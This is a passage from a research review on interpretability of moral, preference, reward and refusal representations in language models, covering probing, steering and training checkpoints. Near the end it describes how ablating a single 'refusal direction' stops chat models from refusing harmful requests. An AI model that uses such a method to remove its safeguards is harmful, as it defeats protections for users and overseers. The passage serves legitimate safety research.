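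They concentrated on attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase. The head's effect is the resulting change in the model's preference for words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong". They then computed

share of a head = |its effect| / (sum of |effects| over all heads)

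The division matters because raw effects make most heads look specific to morality. In an earlier comparison on Llama-3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive controls, which ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had different answer words. The researchers also compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the ending "is morally" and the same answer words for both sets. The average effects were then nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.03.

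The ten heads that appeared most strongly associated with morality in each of 14 models were selected using a separate set of 73 pairs. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral judgments as for judgments of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so if anything the heads accounted for a slightly smaller share of the effect for moral pairs.

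The models also depended on these heads about equally for moral and other norms. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 everyday scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which the researchers had not written, the same ablation removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Ablating ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

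The heads also carry the effect when there is no conduct to judge. They carried about a fifth more of it for norm pairs than for descriptive pairs, such as the harvest example, which at first suggested some specialisation in norms. Liga and colleagues then added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried as large a share of the effect for the raffle as for etiquette or prudence.

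The most direct evidence for a common goodness scale comes from steering. The researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs. Adding this direction three quarters of the way through the model made the answers more favourable for moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. The answers improved for both versions of a pair, so the models judged even mocking the child more favourably. The direction computed from moral pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the non-moral direction.

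The ten heads are only part of the mechanism, since about three quarters of the preference remains after they are removed. The result also depends partly on the answer format. When the models had to choose between the two phrases as option A and option B, ablating the heads did more damage than ablating any random set in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on pairs about other norms. The test materials are also short English phrases completed with a single word, which are very different from a conversation about what someone ought to do.

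### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also searched 14 SAE dictionaries for features that separate moral from neutral prompts and found between 37 and 222 in each. Swapping the endings of phrases in Llama-3.2 1B showed that most of them were detecting the word "morally". In one dictionary, 91 such features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral phrases ending in "morally". The average fell to 0.007 when the same phrases ended in "typically". On neutral phrases, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the ending was changed to "morally".

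The new pairs confirmed this. The features mainly track the word at the position where the researchers took the reading. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. For example, a phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" activated them almost as strongly as one about cruelty to a child. "Ethically" also activated them strongly, and "socially" about half as much as "morally". "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence hardly activated them at all.

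The finding is limited because the dictionaries could miss moral features that exist. They reconstruct whole prompts fairly well but capture little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to the features that Yu and colleagues found, because their vignettes do not end in "morally" and the weakness of those features is a looser association with topics. Still, in both cases the label "moral feature" came from a comparison that features responding to other properties of the text could also have passed.

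### The weak moral label

The models' predictions do reflect which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of" after a few example sentences, every model ranked the annotators' standard first among the five for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Topic alone doesn't explain this. In one matched set, the phrases differed only in who would bear the consequence, as in driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 84% of these cases, the models gave the moral words more probability for the version that endangers someone else, although language models, not people, had checked this set.

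This information influences the verdict only slightly. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers estimated the direction in the activations that leads towards moral words in the output. Removing this direction, or replacing it with another standard's, weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The effect on other pairs was smaller or absent. A classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten evaluation heads with 83% accuracy, but it did equally well on ten random heads, which suggests that the information is available throughout the model.

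### One scale, several dimensions, or both

The three studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies subtract different things. Yu and colleagues subtract one kind of violation from another, so their vectors should mostly capture which kind of norm someone has broken. Liga and colleagues compare a better and a worse act under the same standard, so the subtraction cancels the standard and leaves the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson compares moral sentences with neutral ones, which probably mixes the kind of norm with the verdict.

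A single goodness scale explains why a direction computed from examples about tents, hedges and statistics also improves the verdict on moral acts. The model must represent more than this scale, because with the scale alone it could not distinguish moral matters from aesthetic ones, and the six moral probes would have pointed in almost the same direction.

The evidence for several moral dimensions comes from those probes and from the foundation vectors. Both show that the model represents moral distinctions, but many other features, such as tense and topic, have distinct directions too. Neither study establishes that the model uses different processes to judge a betrayal and a theft, and the dimensions don't form the groups that the theory predicts.

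A general evaluation mechanism with a weak moral label accounts for more of the evidence. The foundation vectors would then be a finer-grained version of that label, which would explain why they are easy to read and why removing similar information changes verdicts by only a few per cent. Yu and colleagues' steering results fit this account because adding a large amount of a signal can change answers even if that signal normally has little effect on them. Liga and colleagues also consider their findings compatible with the other two studies.

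The main uncertainty is what the six moral directions have in common. One could test whether it is evaluation in general by training probes for rude, imprudent and badly reasoned acts, each against its own matched neutral examples. If it is, these probes should resemble the moral probes about as much as the moral probes resemble one another. If their similarity to the moral probes is near zero, the common component represents something narrower, and morality would be the leading candidate.

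## When in training, and at which layers, moral content appears

To find out when a base model picked up moral distinctions, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2, the institute that trains the OLMo models, publishes these along with the finished models, so researchers can run the same probe on each checkpoint and see when it starts to detect a given property.

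In the study behind the earlier comparison of moral, sentiment and syntax probes, Reblitz-Richardson used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. Each step updates the model's weights once, after a batch of about 2.1 million tokens of text, so 36,000 steps come to about 76 billion tokens. The finished model was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints cover roughly the first 3.5% of its training.

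### The order of onset

Reblitz-Richardson dated a property's onset to the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%.

| Property | Onset (step) | Tokens read by then | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 4 billion | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning from mild words | 5,000 | 11 billion | 0.63 |
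| Syntax | 6,000 | 13 billion | 0.59 |

To test moral meaning without loaded words, he wrote 200 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair have the same main verb, and they differ in one or two mild words whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence:

- She lied to her parents to *protect* her younger brother today. / She lied to her parents to *humiliate* her younger brother today.
- He gave the last loaf of bread to the *hungry* stranger at the door. / The same sentence with *wealthy*.

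The dataset has imprecise labels. It marks the second version of each pair as immoral, but giving bread to a wealthy stranger is at worst wasteful.

Probes pass earlier when the vocabulary alone better predicts the label, and the order of onset exactly follows the last column of the table. For loaded words and sentiment, word counts alone score above the 70% threshold, so a probe can pass without the model combining any words. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the onset dates mostly track how accessible the vocabulary is.

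The last two onsets are also too close to rank. He repeated the mild-word experiment with four random splits of the data, which crossed the threshold at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Two of the four came after syntax. The syntax onset comes from a single run and is probably too late because of the averaging over tokens. Even so, loaded words become readable before moral meaning that depends on context, since even the earliest splits crossed the threshold 3,000 steps after the loaded words did.

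### Transfer to unseen constructions

A probe could still learn that "humiliate" goes with one label and "protect" with the other. To rule this out, Reblitz-Richardson divided the pairs into four groups of 50, according to whether the differing words change the motive for an act, its target, its consequence, or the roles and circumstances of the people involved. He trained the probe on three groups and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no differing words with the others.

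The probe averaged 0.848 on the unseen construction in the finished model, with a range of 0.80 to 0.91. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.598 on the same task. Training the probe on pairs of the same construction gave only a slightly higher score, 0.858.

The bag-of-words baseline is weaker than it should be, though. It treats all words as unrelated, so training on "humiliate" doesn't help it classify "hurt". A language model gives such words similar vectors, and a probe could use that similarity without using context. Some of the pairs are evidence against this explanation. "Hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy", but it belongs to the better act, so a probe that merely favoured pleasant words would get the bread example wrong. A classifier trained on averages of the model's word vectors would show how much of the 0.848 depends on context.

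The transfer test, run at every checkpoint, gives a different point in training from the one in the table. Accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.667 at step 2,000, above 0.70 by step 3,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, after which it hardly changed. Moral meaning from context therefore appears somewhere in the first 20 billion tokens, but the exact point depends on the test.

### The noise test

Accuracy on loaded words reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and then barely moved for the remaining 32,000 steps. The representation could still have been changing in ways that accuracy doesn't register. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, fragility. He trained a probe on clean activations, added random noise ε to each test activation, and looked for the amount of noise that ruined the probe:

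critical noise = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60%

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A low critical noise means the encoding is fragile.

Suppose the activation for every test sentence lies a distance m from the probe's boundary, on the correct side. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes the answer only if it pushes the activation more than m towards the other side, so accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The critical noise, at which accuracy falls to 60%, is therefore about four times the distance to the boundary.

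That distance depends on the size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by eight also multiplies m and the critical noise by eight, but makes the two kinds of sentence no easier to tell apart. In OLMo-2 1B, activations in the late layers are about eight times as large as those in the early layers. At step 36,000 the critical noise was 10.0 in the late layers and 1.4 in the early ones, but much of this gap reflects activation size rather than robustness. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size and retrained the probes, the ratio fell from about 7 to about 2. He doesn't claim that even the remaining factor of two is real, since the shape of the activations' spread also differs between layers.

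Rescaling also removed most of the apparent change over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the raw average fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled average was nearly flat, moving from 13.8 to 15.0. Neither series fits Reblitz-Richardson's summary, in a companion paper, that the encoding grows more robust throughout training.

The measure is more useful for comparing models at the same layer. He fine-tuned one copy of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, one on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Moral probes scored 74 to 75% on all three. After rescaling, the copy trained on bare statements had the lowest critical noise, 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from the fables copy ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so this is weak evidence that training on bare moral statements produces a more brittle encoding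 than training on stories.

### Early layers and middle layers

The probes for individual moral foundations work from the first layer onwards. Reblitz-Richardson found that none of them scored below 87.5% at any layer of the finished OLMo-2 1B.

Success that early needs little more than vocabulary. Because the probe reads an average over a sentence's tokens, its score is the average of the tokens' scores:

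w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_T)/T + b

In the first layers, each token's activation still mostly reflects the token itself, so the probe is close to a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed score and averages the results. The directions in these layers also vary more with the choice of training pairs. Retraining on randomly redrawn pairs produced directions with an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers, and generally above 0.80 in the later ones.

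By contrast, moral meaning from mild words is easiest to read at layers 8 to 10 of 16 from the time it appears in training onward. We'd expect this if the model has to combine the words first, and it is better evidence of combination than when the meaning first appears in training. Averaging over all 16 layers therefore understates how well the model encodes such meaning at its best layer.

The same caution about early layers applies to earlier work on harmful requests. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on last-token activations to separate harmful questions from ordinary ones, using models of up to 70 billion parameters from five families. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and exceeded 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on post-trained ones, so Zhou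 and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, the initial training on text prediction.

The result shows that a model doesn't need post-training to distinguish these harmful questions from ordinary ones, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents ethical concepts. Zhou and colleagues took the chance-level score before the first layer as proof that their classifiers weren't overfitting, but the last token's vector contains nothing from the other words in the question until after that layer. The score could jump there simply because the vector now contains information about those words. The harmful questions also came from published safety benchmarks, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so a classifier could partly be detecting style.

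### Evidence from other training runs

Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper used the same 37 checkpoints to track the angles between the six foundation directions. The directions' average cosine similarity was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.31 by step 2,000 and 0.34 by step 5,000, then declined to 0.29. The arrangement of the foundations therefore forms at about the same time as the probes become accurate. Both papers have the same author and use the same training run, so this isn't an independent replication.

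In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes at all 32 layers of 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. Four sets of probes separated true from false answers, toxic from harmless statements about minorities, stereotyped from fair sentences, and privacy-aware from careless ones. A fifth set detected sentences with randomly changed capital letters. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was higher in the middle layers than in the first or last layers.

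This supports the early rise and the advantage of the middle layers in the OLMo result. It doesn't test the order of onset, since it has no pairs that separate loaded words from meaning in context. The capital letters followed the same general pattern as toxicity and fairness, so an early rise is not specific to moral concepts.

Moral content may not be clearest in the middle layers of every model. Yu and colleagues measured how closely SAE features line up with their foundation vectors at different depths. The match was closest in the middle layers of two Llama models, in the early and late layers of a post-trained Qwen2.5 model, and at the very end of a larger Qwen3 model. Their measure differs from probe accuracy, but these results are a reason not to generalise about depth from OLMo and Amber.

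### Stability through post-training

Later training might replace any moral directions that form during pretraining. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked a moral subspace across 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B from pretraining and post-training. Three directions span this subspace, each computed as the difference of means between moral and neutral text in one dataset. The three datasets cover everyday actions, fables and commonsense judgments.

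At step 1,000, the moral subspace had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and by the end this had reached 0.999. It is unclear how early in pretraining step 1,000 falls, because OLMo-3's pretraining has several stages and the refusal measurements plotted beside these come from the third. If the moral measurements do too, the 0.869 was measured on a nearly finished model.

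Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. This lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. The similarity stayed at 0.757 after training on preferences between responses, and between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout reinforcement learning. The refusal direction, by contrast, forms mostly during post-training.

The old direction is still usable at a cosine similarity of 0.757. If the directions are differences of means, 75.7% of the new separation between moral and neutral averages remains along the old direction. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the change as a single rigid rotation, but one cosine is not enough to establish that, because the three directions could also have moved relative to one another. We would also need the same figures for tense or topic, because if fine-tuning turns those directions by 40 degrees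 as well, the rotation is a general effect of fine-tuning.

Steering is also evidence that directions survive later training. Qian and colleagues took a truthfulness vector from an Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the chat model later made from Amber. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a vector from the chat model itself.

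Post-training affects models differently, however. Yu and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1 8B, post-training cut the share of layers where the foundation vectors pointed the wrong way from a third to 4%. In Qwen2.5 7B, it weakened the separation of all five foundations from other text. The pattern of one early rotation followed by stability has so far been shown only in OLMo-3.

### Whether values come before capabilities

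The OLMo checkpoint study compares the onset of moral content only with that of sentiment and syntax. It gives no onset dates for reasoning or coding, so it does not test whether models learn values before they become capable.

A fair test would also have to match the difficulty of the tasks. Spotting the word "betrayed" is comparable to recognising that a passage is about arithmetic, which a probe could presumably also do from vocabulary within the first few billion training tokens. Working out whether a lie was kind or cruel is more like telling a correct sum from an incorrect one, or working code from buggy code. Researchers could write such pairs so that a word-count classifier scores about 0.63, as it does for the mild moral words, and run the probes on the same 37 checkpoints.

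## Directions for utility, preference and reward

Researchers use "utility" for three quantities that a direction in a model's activations might track. All three involve pairwise comparisons, but they differ in what is compared and who judges.

| Meaning of utility | What the judge compares | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Situations a person could be in | Human raters |
| Preference | Outcomes or tasks | The model itself |
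| Reward | Two answers to the same prompt | Human annotators, or an AI in their place |

A direction that represents utility, preference or reward does not necessarily represent the other two. For example, a model can represent that people enjoy a day at the beach without basing any of its choices on that.

### Pleasantness

The first meaning comes from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the ETHICS benchmark. A model gives each scenario s a number U(s). If people find s₁ more pleasant than s₂, the model passes the comparison when U(s₁) > U(s₂). Zou and colleagues used this meaning when they compared ways of finding a utility direction in LLaMA-2. They also plotted the model's activity as it processed the scenarios, and the paths for pleasant scenarios were visibly different from those for unpleasant ones.

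*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) used even less supervision. It took the first principal component of pretrained models' embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, and used labels to determine which end meant higher utility. In some models this direction came close to the 74.6% accuracy of BERT-large, an older language model, after fine-tuning on the whole ETHICS dataset. The benchmark is about pleasantness, so its scenarios vary a lot in that respect, and the first component could capture something else on other text. All of this early work concerns how models represent people's wellbeing and leaves open whether the models have preferences.

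### A model's own preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for those preferences in models' choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

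Choices vary from one repeat to the next, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model. It treats an outcome's utility as a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and assumes that the higher draw wins:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) )

Φ is the normal probability function from the noise test. If x has a mean of 1.5, y has a mean of 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1/1.41), or about 76%.

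A model's choices don't have to fit this pattern. It might prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and no set of means can reproduce such a cycle. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models grew. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

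Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking before the model compares outcomes. As with the moral probes, though, the score comes from the best layer, and an outcome's wording alone may predict much of its rank.

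Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers derived such rates by fitting U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives. If two countries share the slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). The rate is therefore sensitive to small differences in b, and a change of 0.7a in either b is enough to double or halve it.

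### How stable the preferences are

Small changes to a question can greatly change a model's answer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept in return for inconvenience to a user. Changing the prompt's language from English raised the amount in all but two cases, sometimes by two orders of magnitude. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same odds as either gains or losses. In conversational prompts, the advice differed between the two descriptions in 34% of comparisons, compared with 7% when the same description was repeated.

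Neither study repeated the ranking of 500 outcomes, but both are relevant to it, because fitting utilities to averaged choices can produce a coherent ranking even when individual answers depend on wording.

Mazeika and colleagues also relied mainly on stated preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that these often differ from behaviour, and that how much they differ depends on the method of asking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 24 preference profiles to adopt and inferred their preferences twice, once from standard elicitation tasks and once from strategic games. The preferences inferred from the elicitation tasks didn't consistently account for how the models played the games.

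*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the main opposing evidence. It required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, and still found stable preferences, such as for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Because the models had to act on their choices, this coherence is probably not an artefact of hypothetical questions. It is still unclear whether a preference measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another.

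### Reward as one linear layer

Developers who train an assistant on human feedback often use a reward model, which scores answers. It's usually a language model with a single linear layer, called a reward head, on top:

r = w · h

Here h is the network's last-layer activation for a prompt and an answer together. The head, like a linear probe, has far fewer parameters than the network that feeds it. Because the head works only on what the network has already computed, its small size doesn't by itself show that values are simple, though some writers infer this.

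The training data consist of pairs of answers in which an annotator has chosen one. The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a probability:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This formula is nearly the same as the one for a model's own preferences, but it uses a logistic curve instead of a Gaussian one. The choices also come from annotators, so a reward model predicts their preferences rather than its own.

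Suppose that w = (0.5, −1, 1), and that two answers have these invented activations:

| Answer | h | r = w · h |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| b | (1, 1, 1.5) | 1 |

The reward model gives a probability σ(1) = 0.73 of being the better answer. If the annotator did choose a, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose b, it would be 1.31. In the first case, one step of gradient descent on the head, with a learning rate of 1, adds

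(1 − 0.73) × (h(a) − h(b)) = 0.27 × (1, −1, −0.5)

to w, which becomes about (0.77, −1.27, 0.87). The gap between the rewards grows from 1 to 1.6 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.83.

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. A positive reward therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, only that it is more likely to be preferred than an answer with a lower reward.

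### Principal components of human preferences

The reward head is a vector, and one vector may not be enough to represent human preferences. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed h(chosen) − h(rejected) for each of 550,000 comparisons. They then found the principal components of these differences and used each one as a separate reward head.

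On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the first component alone scored 73.5% with a 2-billion-parameter network and 86.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These scores are slightly higher than the 73.3% and 86.2% from heads trained on the same comparisons. The main text doesn't give the share of the variance that the component covers.

Luo and colleagues support the match with a derivation that doesn't work. They conclude that the best w satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is positive and c comes from approximating 1 − σ(x) as ½ + cx. But c is −¼, which makes 2λ/c negative, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The match is therefore an empirical result. A likely reason for it is that both networks were already reward models, and their earlier training had probably spread the activations out along whatever the reward depended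 on.

Later components did better on particular qualities. In the smaller network, the tenth component picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, against 69% for the trained head. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the component as the best of 100 on the test examples. Combining all 100 components, with weights set using five examples of each quality, raised average accuracy across five qualities from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions combined in the same way reached 84.8%, nearly three quarters of the improvement. The results are good evidence that one fixed direction can't capture every kind of preference, but weaker evidence that principal components are the natural units of preference.

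### Preference training in the middle layers

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2 1B on 80 pairs of answers that annotators had ranked. The study copied the post-trained model's activations at one layer into the base model and measured how much this changed the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle layers. At layer 9, copying only the four largest components, which accounted for about 15% of the variance, had about the same average effect as a full copy (161.6 versus 160.3).

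The 15% may be wrong. A table in the same paper gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for those four components. If that is their share of the variance, the copy kept nearly all of it and the result is unsurprising. The measure also compares only two fixed answers, so it wouldn't show whether the altered model could still write sensible text. The two versions differ by all of post-training, which includes much besides learning preferences. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites both component studies as evidence that values are low-dimensional, but one model pair and 80 comparisons add little support for that claim.

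### Preference and valence directions

A direction that predicts a model's choices could represent what the options are rather than how much the model values them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They had Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the activation at the end of each task's prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents a task's content but plays no part in the choice, did worse.

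They then kept the tasks the same and changed the character the model was playing. With Gemma in its usual assistant role, the probe scored harmful responses 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics. With a prompt for an evil character, it scored the harmful responses 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe still scored the harmless ones higher. Gemma's reversal is hard to explain if the direction only describes the task. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

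The researchers steered the models by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 at one extreme to 0.99 at the other, while a random direction had no effect. None of the methods they tried had a comparable effect in Qwen. They also found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences, so the direction they steered with isn't unique.

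The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it is not only about preference. Gilg and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lu and colleagues (2025), whose "Valence-Assent Axis" controls value judgments, sentiment and truth verification in another Qwen model. These results fit the general goodness scale that Liga and colleagues found behind moral and non-moral verdicts.

Other researchers have looked for valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a state. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three such studies:

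- Sofroniew and colleagues derived 171 emotion vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 read. The vectors' first principal component had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how positive each emotion is.
- Ren and colleagues showed models two conversations, formatted as their own, and had them say which made them happier. Probes on twelve models predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, against 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices.
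- Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on a maze with rewarded and penalised tiles, then studied how its internal representations had changed.

Williams argues that these methods don't adequately separate valence from preference, value judgment, role-play or the attribution of feelings to someone else. The emotion vectors have the last problem, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same representations for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. Positive activation may therefore only mean that somebody in the text is happy.

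Steering experiments would benefit from better controls than random directions, which may do nothing. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tests valence steering by having a model choose a zone, and also steers along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These directions are a stricter comparison because in most cases they changed how the model described its surroundings.

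### Ranking an outcome highly and working for it

Gilg and colleagues connect a representation of "good" to a choice between two tasks. To pursue an outcome, a model would also have to change what it does elsewhere to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do this. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between policies and between saving the lives of different groups, defined by religion, nationality or species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy.

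The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
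| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell. A ranking can therefore be coherent and predict choices without motivating extra effort. The models did write worse when a win would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. But the researchers picked those causes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, and a learned aversion to harmful requests could explain the worse writing without any general tendency to work for better outcomes.

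The 2026 evidence separates how a model ranks outcomes from how hard it works for them, but only in behaviour, because Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure activations and Gilg and colleagues didn't measure effort. An experiment could test whether the two are also separate inside the model by adding Gilg and colleagues' preference direction to the activations at the words that describe the sponsor's outcome. If the essays improved, the direction would represent motivation as well as a ranking. If the model chose the outcome more often but wrote no better, the direction would represent only the ranking.

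## Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A chat model that declines to help with a burglary appears both to detect harm and to select a refusal. If the model represents harmfulness and refusal along one direction, changing what it refuses would also change what it represents as harmful. If the directions are separate, the model could comply with a request that it represents as harmful, or refuse one that it represents as harmless.

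### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction, which researchers call the refusal direction, governed refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed it by subtracting the mean activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests, using activations from just before the model begins its reply. Ablating the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones (recounted in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

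The test doesn't show what the direction represents, because the models refused most of the harmful requests and accepted most of the harmless ones. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore mixes harm with refusal. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the models accept or harmless requests that they refuse.

### Two places to read the same request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* to study three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, because both can reflect the whole request.

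At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other activations by which average they resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests. The requests on which the model misbehaved gave opposite results at the two positions.

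| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |

Activations at the end of the request mainly group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template mainly group by whether the model is about to refuse. These patterns hold on average, and individual requests can fall in the other group. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

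The two directions come from different tokens, so some of the difference between them could be due to token position. Results from Chua and colleagues make this less likely. They computed both directions again from the model's replies. In the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness directions from the request and the reply were similar, and so were the two refusal directions. Harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular in these layers, but in the middle layers all four directions were close together. The same structure recurred in five model families, so the separation is fairly general, though it holds only in some layers.

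Harmfulness and refusal may each correspond to more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although they have similar effects when used for steering.

### The inverted question

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, it produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. These results can't show whether the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment or only makes it refuse.

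Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm calls for an affirmative answer. They gave the model a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

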